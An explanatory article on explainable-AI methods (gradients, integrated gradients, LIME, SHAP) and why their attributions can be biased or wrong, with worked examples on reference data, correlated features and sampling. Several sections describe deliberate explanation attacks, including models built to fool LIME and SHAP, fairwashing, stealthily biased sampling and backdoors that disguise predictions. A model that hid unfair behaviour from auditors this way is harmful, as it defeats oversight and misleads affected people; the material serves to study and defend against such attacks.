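# How statistical bias and adversarial attacks make AI explanations inaccurate, and the risks of relying on them

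## What an explanation method computes, and the ways it can be wrong

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a family of methods for explaining why a machine-learning model gave a particular output, or how the model behaves overall. Developers use these explanations to debug models. Auditors, doctors, judges and customers use them to decide whether to accept a model's output. Some of the demand for explanations comes from law. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites the US Fair Credit Reporting Act and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which require information about the reasoning behind certain decisions. But a separate computation produces the explanation, and the explanation can be false without any change in the model's output.

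A model can refuse a loan solely because of the applicant's gender, while the explanation lists the share of income the loan would take as the main reason. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built such a model on German Credit, a public dataset of about 1,000 loan applicants. On the applicants held out for testing, its decisions matched a pure gender rule every time. Yet LIME, a popular explanation method, gave its top score to the loan rate as a percentage of income for 91% of them.

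Slack and colleagues produced this result deliberately, but similar errors arise unintentionally from the way a method samples data or fills in missing values. Some explanations are correct but seem wrong because the reader assumed the method computes something else. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs to know something about what each method computes.

### The model, the explanation and the reference data

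A model f takes an input x (a list of feature values, such as income, age and loan size) and returns an output f(x). In their survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) write the explanation as g(f, x), a function of both the model and the data.

A local explanation covers one output, such as a refused loan, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour across a whole dataset. The best-studied local explanations are feature attributions, which score each feature by how much it contributed to the output. Adding up the absolute values of each feature's scores over many inputs gives a simple global explanation.

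Most attribution methods also need reference data, which are the inputs they compare with the one being explained. Researchers call a single reference point the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common choices of reference, including all zeros, the population average, a sample of training records, and a structured stand-in such as a blurred copy of an image. The choice can change the explanation. For example, an applicant's income may count heavily against them when they are compared with the average borrower, but hardly at all when they are compared with other people on low pay.

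### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied it to image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They started from linear models, where the score is a weighted sum of pixels and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, with the gradient as its weights. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel, so the method takes very little compute.

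The gradient can mislead because it describes the model only at the input itself. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example in which the output rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, uses a baseline x′. It draws a straight line from x′ to x, averages the gradient along the line, and multiplies by the distance each feature has travelled:

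score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the one-variable example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives the correct score of 1. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness, but they depend on the baseline. For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image because the network's output for it is close to zero.

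### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to fit a simple linear model around one input. For a text classifier it works like this:

1. Treat each word of the document as a switch that is on or off.
2. Make many copies of the document with random words switched off.
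3. Run the model on every copy and record the outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted outputs, using only a handful of words. Its coefficients are the scores.

For images, each switch is a patch of similar pixels that LIME can grey out. LIME chooses the linear model h that minimises Σ π(z)(f(z) − h(z))² plus a penalty on the number of words or patches in h. The sum is over the altered copies z, and π(z) is the weight of each copy.

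LIME can reveal faults in a classifier that its accuracy does not show. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on messages outside its training set. LIME's top words for one message included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

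The LIME paper also acknowledges two limits of the method. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of patches can express that, because the colour is everywhere in the picture. And if the model curves sharply even close to the input, a linear model may not be able to describe it. LIME can report how well its linear model fits, but it measures the fit on the altered copies. Many of those are off-data points, inputs of a kind that real data does not contain, and the model being explained may behave differently on them.

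### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory, dating from 1953, for sharing a joint payoff among players. In XAI the features are the players and the output is the payoff. Imagine the features joining one at a time, in some order, and note how much the output changes as each joins. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. Written out for d features:

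φᵢ = Σ over S of ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

S runs over every group of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in the group, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random ordering of the features.

SHAP is the software that applies this rule to models. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, justified it with a uniqueness theorem. Among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values meet three conditions:

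- the scores, together with a base value, add up to the model's output
- a feature that is absent gets a score of zero
- a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

The theorem is sound, but it takes v(S) as given, and someone has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent. Most models cannot run on an input with blanks in it. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the output to expect given the features in S, and then, to make the calculation practical, offer the option of treating the features as independent of one another. The software then fills the blanks from reference data, which again creates off-data points. There is also the cost. With d features there are 2ᵈ groups to evaluate, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features. Beyond that, general-purpose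 versions of SHAP sample some of the groups and estimate the rest. (Faster exact algorithms exist for tree-based models.)

Three other kinds of explanation appear often in the literature. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method of the same name for image networks, which uses gradients to weight the feature maps in a late layer and combines them into a coarse heatmap of the regions that raised the score. A partial dependence plot is a global explanation that shows how the model's average prediction changes as one feature varies. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input, ideally as close to the original as possible, that would have led the model to a different decision ("with an income £3,000 higher, you would have got the loan").

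### One small model, worked by hand

Suppose a model with two features computes f(a, b) = 2a + b + ab, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The four relevant outputs are f(0, 0) = 0, f(1, 0) = 2, f(0, 1) = 1 and f(1, 1) = 4.

If a joins first, it raises the output from 0 to 2, and b then raises it from 2 to 4, so each contributes 2. If b joins first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and a then raises it from 1 to 4, so b contributes 1 and a contributes 3. Averaging over the two orders gives a Shapley value of 2.5 for a and 1.5 for b. The two values sum to 4, the whole output.

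The gradient is (2 + b, 1 + a), which at (1, 1) is (3, 2). These numbers sum to 5, which is not an error. The 3 means that a tiny increase in a would raise the output by about three times as much as a itself increases. The Shapley value of 2.5 is a's share of the difference between the baseline and the present output. The gradient is therefore the right choice for finding the effect of a small change, and the Shapley value for dividing up the existing result. If a bar chart is labelled only "feature importance", a reader cannot tell which of the two it shows.

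| Method | Baseline | Score for a | Score for b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | none | 3 | 2 |
| Shapley value | (0, 0) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| LIME-style fit, nearer points weighted more | (0, 0) | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| Shapley value | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 |

The LIME row depends on the weights, which are 1 for the original input, ½ for each point with one feature switched off, and ¼ for the point with both off. With equal weights, the scores would be 2.5 and 1.5. At (1, 1), the fitted line returns 3.89, while the model returns 4. Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that uses the same kind of regression, removes this discrepancy by forcing the line to match the model's output at both the baseline and the input. With that constraint, the regression gives scores of exactly 2.5 and 1.5.

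Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here, but they can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(a, b) with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to a, because a is the smaller value all along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley values are ½ each, because the output stays at 0 unless both features change. The paper calls preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

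The last row of the table changes only the baseline. Feature a now has the same value in the baseline as in the input, so it gets no credit. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that scores are meaningful only together with the choices behind them.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two, and that this is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be worse in this case than an obviously poor one, because the judge has no reason to discount it.

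They also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words as important when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with these explanations than without them, because the sensible-looking ones go with right answers, even though every explanation is false. So users' approval or improved performance doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) warns that an expert may also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct explanation.

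Later experiments support this distinction. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compared ways of training models so that their explanations highlight the evidence people consider relevant, using data that also contained a misleading shortcut. Two of the training objectives improved plausibility more consistently than faithfulness. A third could make models more robust to a change in the shortcut while making their explanations less faithful.

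*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The loan explanation fails by this standard. An applicant who believed it would expect a smaller loan to change the decision. It would not, but changing the entry for gender would. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any explanation simpler than the model must lose something, so there will always be counter-examples. They would rather researchers establish where a method is faithful enough to use.

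### Bias in the explanation, the model and the reader

"Bias" has three meanings in this field. Explanation bias is a systematic error in the explanation that remains however many samples the method takes. Unfairness is a property of the model, such as treating men and women differently. Cognitive bias is in the person reading the explanation. Each can occur without the others. If a loan model relies mainly on gender and its explanation ranks gender first, the model is unfair but the explanation is unbiased. If a fair model comes with the same explanation, the explanation is wrong. A loan officer given an accurate explanation may still notice only the parts that fit a decision already made.

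Phillips and colleagues similarly distinguish the accuracy of a decision from the accuracy of its explanation, since either can be right while the other is wrong. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, sort failures by whether they start in the system or in the user's reading. They count methods that follow a fixed formula, such as gradient methods, as faithful by design. That is true if "faithful" means only that the software evaluated the formula correctly. But a correctly computed gradient can still fail to show what produced the output, as in Sundararajan's flat function, where it gives the only feature a score of zero.

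The term "heuristic risk" has no settled meaning and can refer to either of two dangers. In computing, a heuristic is a procedure that tends to work but comes with no guarantee. Lundberg and Lee observe that LIME's weights and penalty are heuristic choices, so its scores can fail to add up to the model's output. One danger is that someone treats such scores as proof. Jacovi and Goldberg cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which even experts placed too much trust in explanations that carried no guarantee.

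In psychology, a heuristic is a mental shortcut. Heuristic risk in this sense is the danger that a reader takes a convincing explanation as a sign that the output is right and stops checking the output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on the explanations that language models write for their own answers, cites studies in which people often found such explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. This can lead to overreliance, which means accepting a model's wrong outputs. The two risks make each other worse, but they need different remedies, since a mathematical guarantee on the scores would not help a reader who never looks at the output.

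### Where an attacker can intervene

An explanation attack is a deliberate change that makes an explanation false. An attacker can make the change in four places, including the model and the data that the explanation depends on, and the step where someone delivers it.

| What the attacker changes | What stays about the same | What becomes false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The input | The model's output for that input | The explanation of that output |
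| The model | The outputs on ordinary data | The explanations of some or all outputs |
| The reference data | The model and its outputs | Scores measured against that data |
| The report itself | The model, the data and the outputs | Whatever the supplier chooses to misstate |

Baniecki and Biecek state the basic condition for the input case. The attacker replaces x with a slightly different x′ such that

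f(x) ≈ f(x′) while g(f, x) ≠ g(f, x′).

An explanation attack changes the explanation but leaves the prediction about the same, so an operator who monitors only the model's accuracy will see nothing unusual. An ordinary adversarial example aims instead to make f(x′) differ from f(x).

Each route has its own constraints. *SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger's survey of the same field from computer security, describes attackers who must keep a change to an input too small for people to notice, or confine it to one patch of an image. An attacker who alters the model must get it past tests before deployment. The altered model may only need to match the original's accuracy, or it may have to agree with the original in every case, including the original's mistakes. The loan model of Slack and colleagues is an example of this kind of attack. Tampering with the reference data requires no access to the model's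 parameters, only some influence over which records the explanation method uses for comparison.

The strongest attacker that Noppel and Wressnegger consider controls the entire system, including the explanation. A company that runs a model and also explains it to customers or regulators normally has this much control. This makes fairwashing possible, which means using a misleading explanation to present an unfair model as fair.

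Some attacks do not meet the basic condition. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, trained into a model, that appears only when an input contains a chosen pattern. Baniecki and Biecek list backdoor attacks that change both the prediction and the explanation, so that the false explanation draws attention away from the false prediction. They also list others that change only the prediction.

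## Bias from reference data, sampling and correlated features

An explanation can also be false without any tampering. The usual cause is the values that most attribution methods substitute for a missing feature. If the features depend on one another, the resulting input may be unlike anything in the data. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that takes both gender and pregnancy status. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model evaluate pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

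### Scores that rest on impossible inputs

Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are equal in every real record, perhaps because two sensors measure the same temperature, and that a model computes

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂).

On real data the bracket is always zero, so the model returns x₁. But to explain the output at (1, 1) against the baseline (0, 0), a Shapley calculation also uses two inputs that cannot occur, with f(1, 0) = 11 and f(0, 1) = −10. In either order, adding x₁ raises the output by 11 and adding x₂ lowers it by 10, so the scores are 11 and −10. They add up to the correct total of 1, but they make it look as if two strong influences almost cancel out.

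The scores describe the formula correctly, but nothing in the training data fixes the number 10. Changing it to 0 would not change the model's output for any real record, but the scores would become 1 and 0. Changing it to 1,000 would make them 1,001 and −1,000.

Hooker and Mentch exempt gradients and LIME from this criticism because both stay close to the data, but that doesn't avoid the problem here. The gradient is also (11, −10), because even a slight change to x₁ alone breaks the rule that the two features are equal.

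Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, found large errors on Boston Housing, a standard dataset of 506 house values in thousands of dollars. Their linear regression with pairwise interactions explained about 92% of the variance in test data. It predicted 6.0 for house 63, whose actual value was 8.8. SHAP gave the property-tax feature a score of 448 for this house. One of the predictions used to calculate that score was about −1,000, or minus $1 million.

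The type of model matters a lot. Borgonovo and colleagues found that a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) suffered much less. One reason is that a forest averages values from its training data, so its prediction can't fall to −1,000. The prediction can still be wrong, as Hooker and Mentch showed with permutation importance, a global score that measures how much worse a model predicts after someone shuffles one feature's column.

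One simulation used data generated from a known formula with ten features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. Those two had the same coefficient as three others, so all five should have ranked equally. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a larger coefficient. Plain linear models ranked the features correctly.

A smaller simulation shows why. In it, x₂ has no effect on the outcome but is strongly correlated with x₁. When shuffling produces a point with a high x₁ and a low x₂, the forest has no training data nearby. Some of its trees predict an average from the high end of the data and others predict one from the low end, so the forest's predictions change and x₂ looks important.

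The two main remedies are to choose substitute values that fit the record's other features, or to drop or shuffle the feature and train a new model. In some real cases, retraining changes how important a feature looks. When Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant after retraining. However, results from retraining describe the new model rather than the original one.

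Choosing substitutes that fit is hard. Borgonovo and colleagues first convert every feature to a normal distribution, which keeps the new values within the observed range. They then predict each feature from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and add them back. On the housing regression, this cut the importance of a land-zoning feature from about 220 to 0.72. Their second method, also designed to stay close to the data, left it at 54. Both methods' guarantees hold only if the features depend on one another in a particular way, known as a Gaussian copula.

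These remedies also change what importance means. For the formula with ten features, Borgonovo and colleagues calculated each correlated feature's true score when the substitute values fit the other features. The score fell from 0.167 to 0.033 as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, although the coefficient stayed the same. Two identical features would each score zero by this measure, since either can replace the other. Hooker and Mentch consider the most reliable check to be removing such features together and then retraining.

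### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

For Shapley values, the same choice comes down to the definition of v(S), the output when only the features in S are present.

- The marginal version draws the missing features from the reference data without regard to the known ones: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
- The conditional version draws them from records that match the known ones: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

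The two versions agree when the features are independent and generally differ otherwise. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) points out that the marginal version keeps the missing features consistent with each other and breaks only their link to the known features.

A simple example is the model f = x₁, where again x₁ = x₂ in all real data, and both equal 1 half the time and −1 the other half. The average output is 0, and the task is to explain the output of 1 at (1, 1). Under the marginal version, knowing x₂ doesn't change the expected output, so x₂ scores 0 and x₁ scores 1. Under the conditional version, knowing either feature determines the output, so whichever comes first gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature ½, even though the model doesn't use x₂.

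| Model | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 1 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| x₂ | 0 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂) | 11 and −10 | ½ and ½ |

The marginal scores differ between the three models, but partly because the models behave differently on inputs that never occur. The conditional scores depend only on how the models behave on real data, where all three give the same outputs.

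*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for the marginal version. It distinguishes a person's actual features from the numbers entered into the model. Changing one entered number doesn't change the others, so the missing features should keep their ordinary distribution. This argument relies on only one causal fact, that a model's inputs cause its output.

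Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations and treated marginal expectations as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal expectations are the right choice. They criticise attempts to improve on the approximation, including *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019), which estimates the conditional distribution more accurately.

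One argument for conditional values is that marginal values rely on impossible inputs. Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue that evaluating a model on inputs unlike the real data produces incorrect explanations and can hide the model's implicit dependence on a sensitive attribute. Suppose a lender's model reads an applicant's postcode but not their ethnicity, and the two are closely linked. Marginal values give ethnicity a score of zero, while conditional values give it a nonzero score. An attacker can also exploit marginal values by building a model that behaves differently on inputs unlike the real data.

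Computing conditional values requires estimating how the missing features are distributed given every possible group of known features. Errors in those estimates cause errors in the scores.

Whether marginal or conditional values are appropriate depends on the question. An auditor needs marginal values to find out whether the software reads the ethnicity field, and conditional values, or a direct comparison of outcomes, to find out whether its decisions correlate with ethnicity. Auditors checking for discrimination will usually need to answer both questions.

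A third option is to use causal knowledge about the world. Marginal values are often called "interventional", but the intervention is on the model's input fields. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) therefore reserves the word "causal" for values that also account for how the features affect each other in reality. A related proposal, asymmetric Shapley values, uses only the orders in which causes are added before their effects. For f = x₁ with conditional values, this gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1 and 0 if x₁ causes x₂, and 0 and 1 if x₂ causes x₁. These scores depend entirely on the causal order, which the user has to supply.

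### Suppressor variables

Correlated features cause a second problem, which doesn't require impossible inputs. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, set out the simplest case. Let x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal to predict and d is unrelated noise. For example, one microphone might pick up speech and background hum while another picks up only the hum. The model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly.

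On its own, x₂ contains no information about the signal, yet the model weights it as heavily as x₁. If s = 1 and d = 2, the input is (3, 2), and the Shapley values against a zero baseline are 3 and −2. Conditional Shapley values reduce the problem but do not remove it. They are 1.25 and −0.25 if s and d are independent standard normal variables. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable, because it improves a prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

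Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, simulate a patient who eats breakfast before a blood-glucose test that requires fasting. The patient's glucose is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated in the simulation, but under conditional Shapley values, a large breakfast counts as evidence against diabetes.

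With the 15% diabetes rate and the noise level that Martin and Haufe use, the formula gives a 96% chance of diabetes for a reading of 125 after 20 grams of carbohydrate. After 60 grams, the same reading gives only a 3% chance, because the meal accounts for most of the rise. A good model has to correct for the meal, but a reader who sees only the scores may conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

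Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming and their colleagues put suppressors at the centre of a wider criticism of XAI. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, they define the statistical association property, which a method has if a non-zero score always means that the feature is associated with the target. They list LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations among the methods that lack it. Using a simpler model doesn't avoid the problem, since the weights of a linear model also lack this property.

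This problem affects most uses of explanations. If a hiring model gives weight to sex, it may be using a link between sex and job performance, or it may be removing irrelevant variation related to sex from another feature. Users cannot tell which from the score alone. A common test of explanations is to delete a highly scored feature and check whether accuracy drops. This doesn't help either, because deleting a suppressor also lowers accuracy, so the explanation passes.

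An obvious objection is that the model does use x₂, since the hum returns when the second microphone is unplugged. *Explainable AI needs formalization* partly accepts this, acknowledging that most attribution methods aim to identify the features a model uses, and that a developer deciding which features to drop may want that information.

Much of the remaining dispute is about what it means for a model to "use" a feature. If the hum in the room gets louder, both readings rise and the output stays the same, but if someone alters only the second reading, the output changes. Haufe and colleagues emphasise the first kind of change, while Janzing and colleagues define importance by the second. The score for x₂ is faithful under that definition. However, a doctor or scientist is likely to infer from a high score that the feature is connected with the disease, which does not follow.

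Requiring every feature with a nonzero score to be associated with the target can exclude features that help determine it. Suppose the target is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Neither coin alone is associated with the target, but together they determine it, so a method that met the requirement would have to give both coins a score of zero. Martin and Haufe agree that looking at features one at a time is not enough. Their alternative, cc-Shapley, calculates what would happen if someone set the other features to given values, instead of observing those values. It gives carbohydrate no importance in the breakfast example, but it needs a causal diagram, which generally can't be worked out from data alone.

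For linear models, a correction called Pattern requires less computation. It relates the model's output to each feature separately. In the microphone case, the output is s, which has no relationship with x₂, so x₂ scores zero. Gjølbye and colleagues extend Pattern to non-linear models with PatternLocal, which starts from the local linear model that LIME or Kernel SHAP produces.

Suppressors can be hard to recognise in images. *Feature salience* (2026) describes a watermark that overlaps the object to be classified. The best model may need to detect the watermark to subtract it, so a heatmap that highlights the watermark doesn't prove that the model is relying on it as a shortcut. *Explainable AI needs formalization* also cites a controlled study in which explanation methods favoured visually striking features, whether those features were informative, irrelevant or absent from the training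 images.

### The choice of baseline

The choice of baseline matters even when features are independent. Integrated gradients assigns a score of zero to any feature that matches the baseline, so with a black baseline, black pixels always score zero, even when the model is identifying a black object.

A baseline made of averages can fall outside the real data. For example, a yes-or-no feature may average 0.4, a value no real person has. Using many real records as the baseline avoids this, but a feature's score then depends on how unusual its value is as well as how much weight the model gives the feature.

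In an example discussed by Janzing and colleagues, a model adds two independent features, f = x₁ + x₂, each of which is either 1 or 2, and the input is (2, 2). Suppose x₁ equals 2 in 90% of records and x₂ equals 2 in 10%. Their averages are 1.9 and 1.1, so x₁ scores 0.1 and x₂ scores 0.9, although the model gives them equal weight. Janzing and colleagues consider this result, which some researchers had called a defect, reasonable because a value further from its average does more to explain why the output is unusual. That defence is fair if the reader knows that the scores are meant to explain what is unusual about the output. A reader who mistakes them for the model's weights will think it gives x₂ nine times the weight of x₁.

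### Errors from small samples

Calculating marginal values over a whole dataset is slow, so software often uses a sample. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) reports that two of the main explainers in the SHAP library drew 100 rows at random from any larger reference dataset.

A sample of 100 rows can be too small to get even the sign of a score right. Suppose incomes have a standard deviation of £20,000, and a linear model favours higher incomes. The average of 100 randomly drawn incomes will typically miss the true average by about £2,000. If an applicant earns £1,000 less than the true average, the score for income should be slightly negative. But in about 31% of samples it will be positive, and the explanation will count income in the applicant's favour. With 10,000 rows, this would almost never happen.

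Small samples can also leave out entire groups. If a group makes up 1% of the dataset, a random sample of 100 rows will contain nobody from that group 37% of the time.

Laberge and colleagues show that the errors in such estimates approach a normal distribution, so software could report a margin of error beside each score. Using more rows reduces this kind of error, unless whoever supplies them has picked them to mislead. It doesn't solve the problem of impossible inputs, because a larger sample only gives a more precise average over the wrong points.

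Randomness also comes from sampling feature groups when there are too many to evaluate them all. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) lists instability among the ways explanations fail, and gives the example of an approximate SHAP explanation of a credit score in which the important features change when someone reruns it with a new random seed. Fixing the seed makes the result repeatable but hides how much it depends on chance.

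A common importance score for decision trees is biased towards features with more possible split points. A tree grows by repeatedly splitting the data at whichever point most improves its predictions, and the score adds up the improvements from each feature. A yes-or-no feature can be split at only one point, but a numerical feature with 100 distinct values can be split at 99, so it has many more chances to fit random noise. Even a column of random numbers can therefore get a fairly high score. Hooker and Mentch cite work by Strobl and colleagues that documents this bias, and they note that corrections exist.

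### LIME's samples and neighbourhood

LIME's scores vary from run to run because it chooses its altered copies at random. As a simplified example, suppose two words have true coefficients of 0.05 and 0.04, each word is switched off in half the copies, all copies count equally, and the linear model typically misses the real output by 0.1. LIME would then put the two words in the wrong order about 36% of the time with 100 copies, and less than 1% of the time with 5,000.

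The width of the neighbourhood is a harder problem, because someone must decide how quickly a copy's weight falls with its distance from the input. For example, if the curve f(x) = x³ − x is explained at x = 0 and the weighted copies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the slope of the best-fitting line is 3σ² − 1. With σ = 0.1 the slope is −0.97, so increasing x appears to lower the output, but with σ = 1 the slope is 2, so increasing x appears to raise it.

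Both lines are correct for their own neighbourhoods, since the line fitted to the narrow one approximates the gradient and the line fitted to the wide one follows the broader trend. Taking more samples would only make each estimate more precise. A user who sees a single bar chart cannot tell that another width would have reversed the result.

### Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

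An explanation method can be accurate on average and still be wrong for some people. Suppose a model's output rises with a feature x for 90% of people, f = x, and falls with it for the other 10%, f = −x. A developer summarises the model with a straight line through zero. If x has the same spread around zero in both groups, the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.8. This line accounts for 64% of the variation in the model's output overall and 96% in the majority, but it gets the direction of the effect wrong for everyone in the minority.

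*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan et al., 2022) tested four explanation methods that imitate a complex model with a simpler one, using two types of complex model and real data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and the US justice system. The simpler model matched the complex one significantly more closely for some demographic groups than for others. Training methods designed to protect the worst-served groups narrowed these gaps in some settings but not all.

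*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai et al., 2022) examined more aspects of explanation quality, including stability. Across three datasets and six explanation methods, it found that disparities between groups were more likely when the model was complex and non-linear. That fits the arithmetic above, since a straight line can match a linear model equally well for everybody. In both studies, an average over the whole population could hide the disparities, so developers who report how well an explanation fits should report it for each group.

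More recent work often uses a different standard. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, defines a fair explanation as one whose distribution does not depend on a protected attribute once the features relevant to the task are fixed. In its example, two loan applicants differ only in their protected group. Both get the loan, so comparing approval rates would reveal no difference, but in the explanations debt counts more heavily against one applicant and income counts more in favour of the other.

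However, making explanations the same across groups can conflict with making them equally accurate. If the model treats debt differently in the two groups, faithful explanations must also differ between them. Differences in explanations between groups are therefore evidence about the model only if they are about equally faithful for each group. Popoola and Sheppard add that observational data cannot establish this kind of fairness without causal assumptions, and conclude that after-the-fact explanations cannot certify it.

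Popoola and Sheppard also describe methods from 2025 and 2026 that build the requirement into training by penalising a model when its explanations differ between groups. This could make the model's reasoning more even-handed. But the penalty acts on the measured explanation, so a model could also avoid it by shifting the unequal treatment to behaviour that the explanation method doesn't detect. According to the survey, people in every group should also be equally able to understand an explanation and act on it, but no existing metric covers this requirement.

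## What attributions cannot show even when computed exactly

Better reference data and larger samples would reduce many of the errors described so far, but even an exact score can fail to answer a reader's question. For example, two models might each use a single feature t, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The first model is f(t) = t. The second rises with slope 2 until it reaches 1.5 at t = 0.75, then falls with slope 2, passing through 1 at t = 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so Shapley values and integrated gradients give t a score of 1 in both cases. The score doesn't show that a small increase in t from 1 would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

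Two models can also behave identically near the input and get different scores. A third model's output falls steadily from 1 at t = 0 to 0.5 at t = 0.5, then climbs back to 1 at t = 1. This model is the same as the first from t = 0.5 upwards, but t gets a score of 0.

### No better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such examples exist around any input, for a wide range of models. Their theorem covers every attribution method that has two properties:

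- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference data.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score is what it would be if its function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. When a model has only one feature, completeness alone determines that feature's score, so any other complete method would also have given the models above identical scores.

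The theorem treats reading an explanation as a hypothesis test. A user wants to know how the output responds when one feature changes slightly from its current value. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the attribution scores and decides whether to reject the null hypothesis. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both are worst-case values, so a test must work for every model that fits the hypothesis.

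A perfect test has a specificity and a sensitivity of 1. A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets ½ for each, and one who always rejects gets 0 and 1. In both of these cases the two numbers add up to 1. The theorem states that with a complete and linear method they can never add up to more:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Most of Bilodeau and colleagues' proof shows how to build a model with any chosen behaviour inside the window and any chosen score for the feature. The construction bends the model outside the window until the total equals that score, much as the second model above bends at t = 0.75.

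We can build two models with the same score, one that rises inside the window and one that falls. The user sees the same score for both, so they reject the null hypothesis with the same probability p in each case. The specificity is then at most 1 − p and the sensitivity at most p.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary on both sides of the window and the reference data contain some values outside it, which is true of almost any dataset. Second, the class of models can combine any chosen behaviour inside the window with straight-line pieces outside it. Reasonably large neural networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, can do this. The second assumption fails for linear models, whose scores do reveal how each feature affects the output.

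### Typical models and narrower questions

A worst case need not describe a typical model, since training may rarely produce a network that bends just outside the window. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also look at averages.

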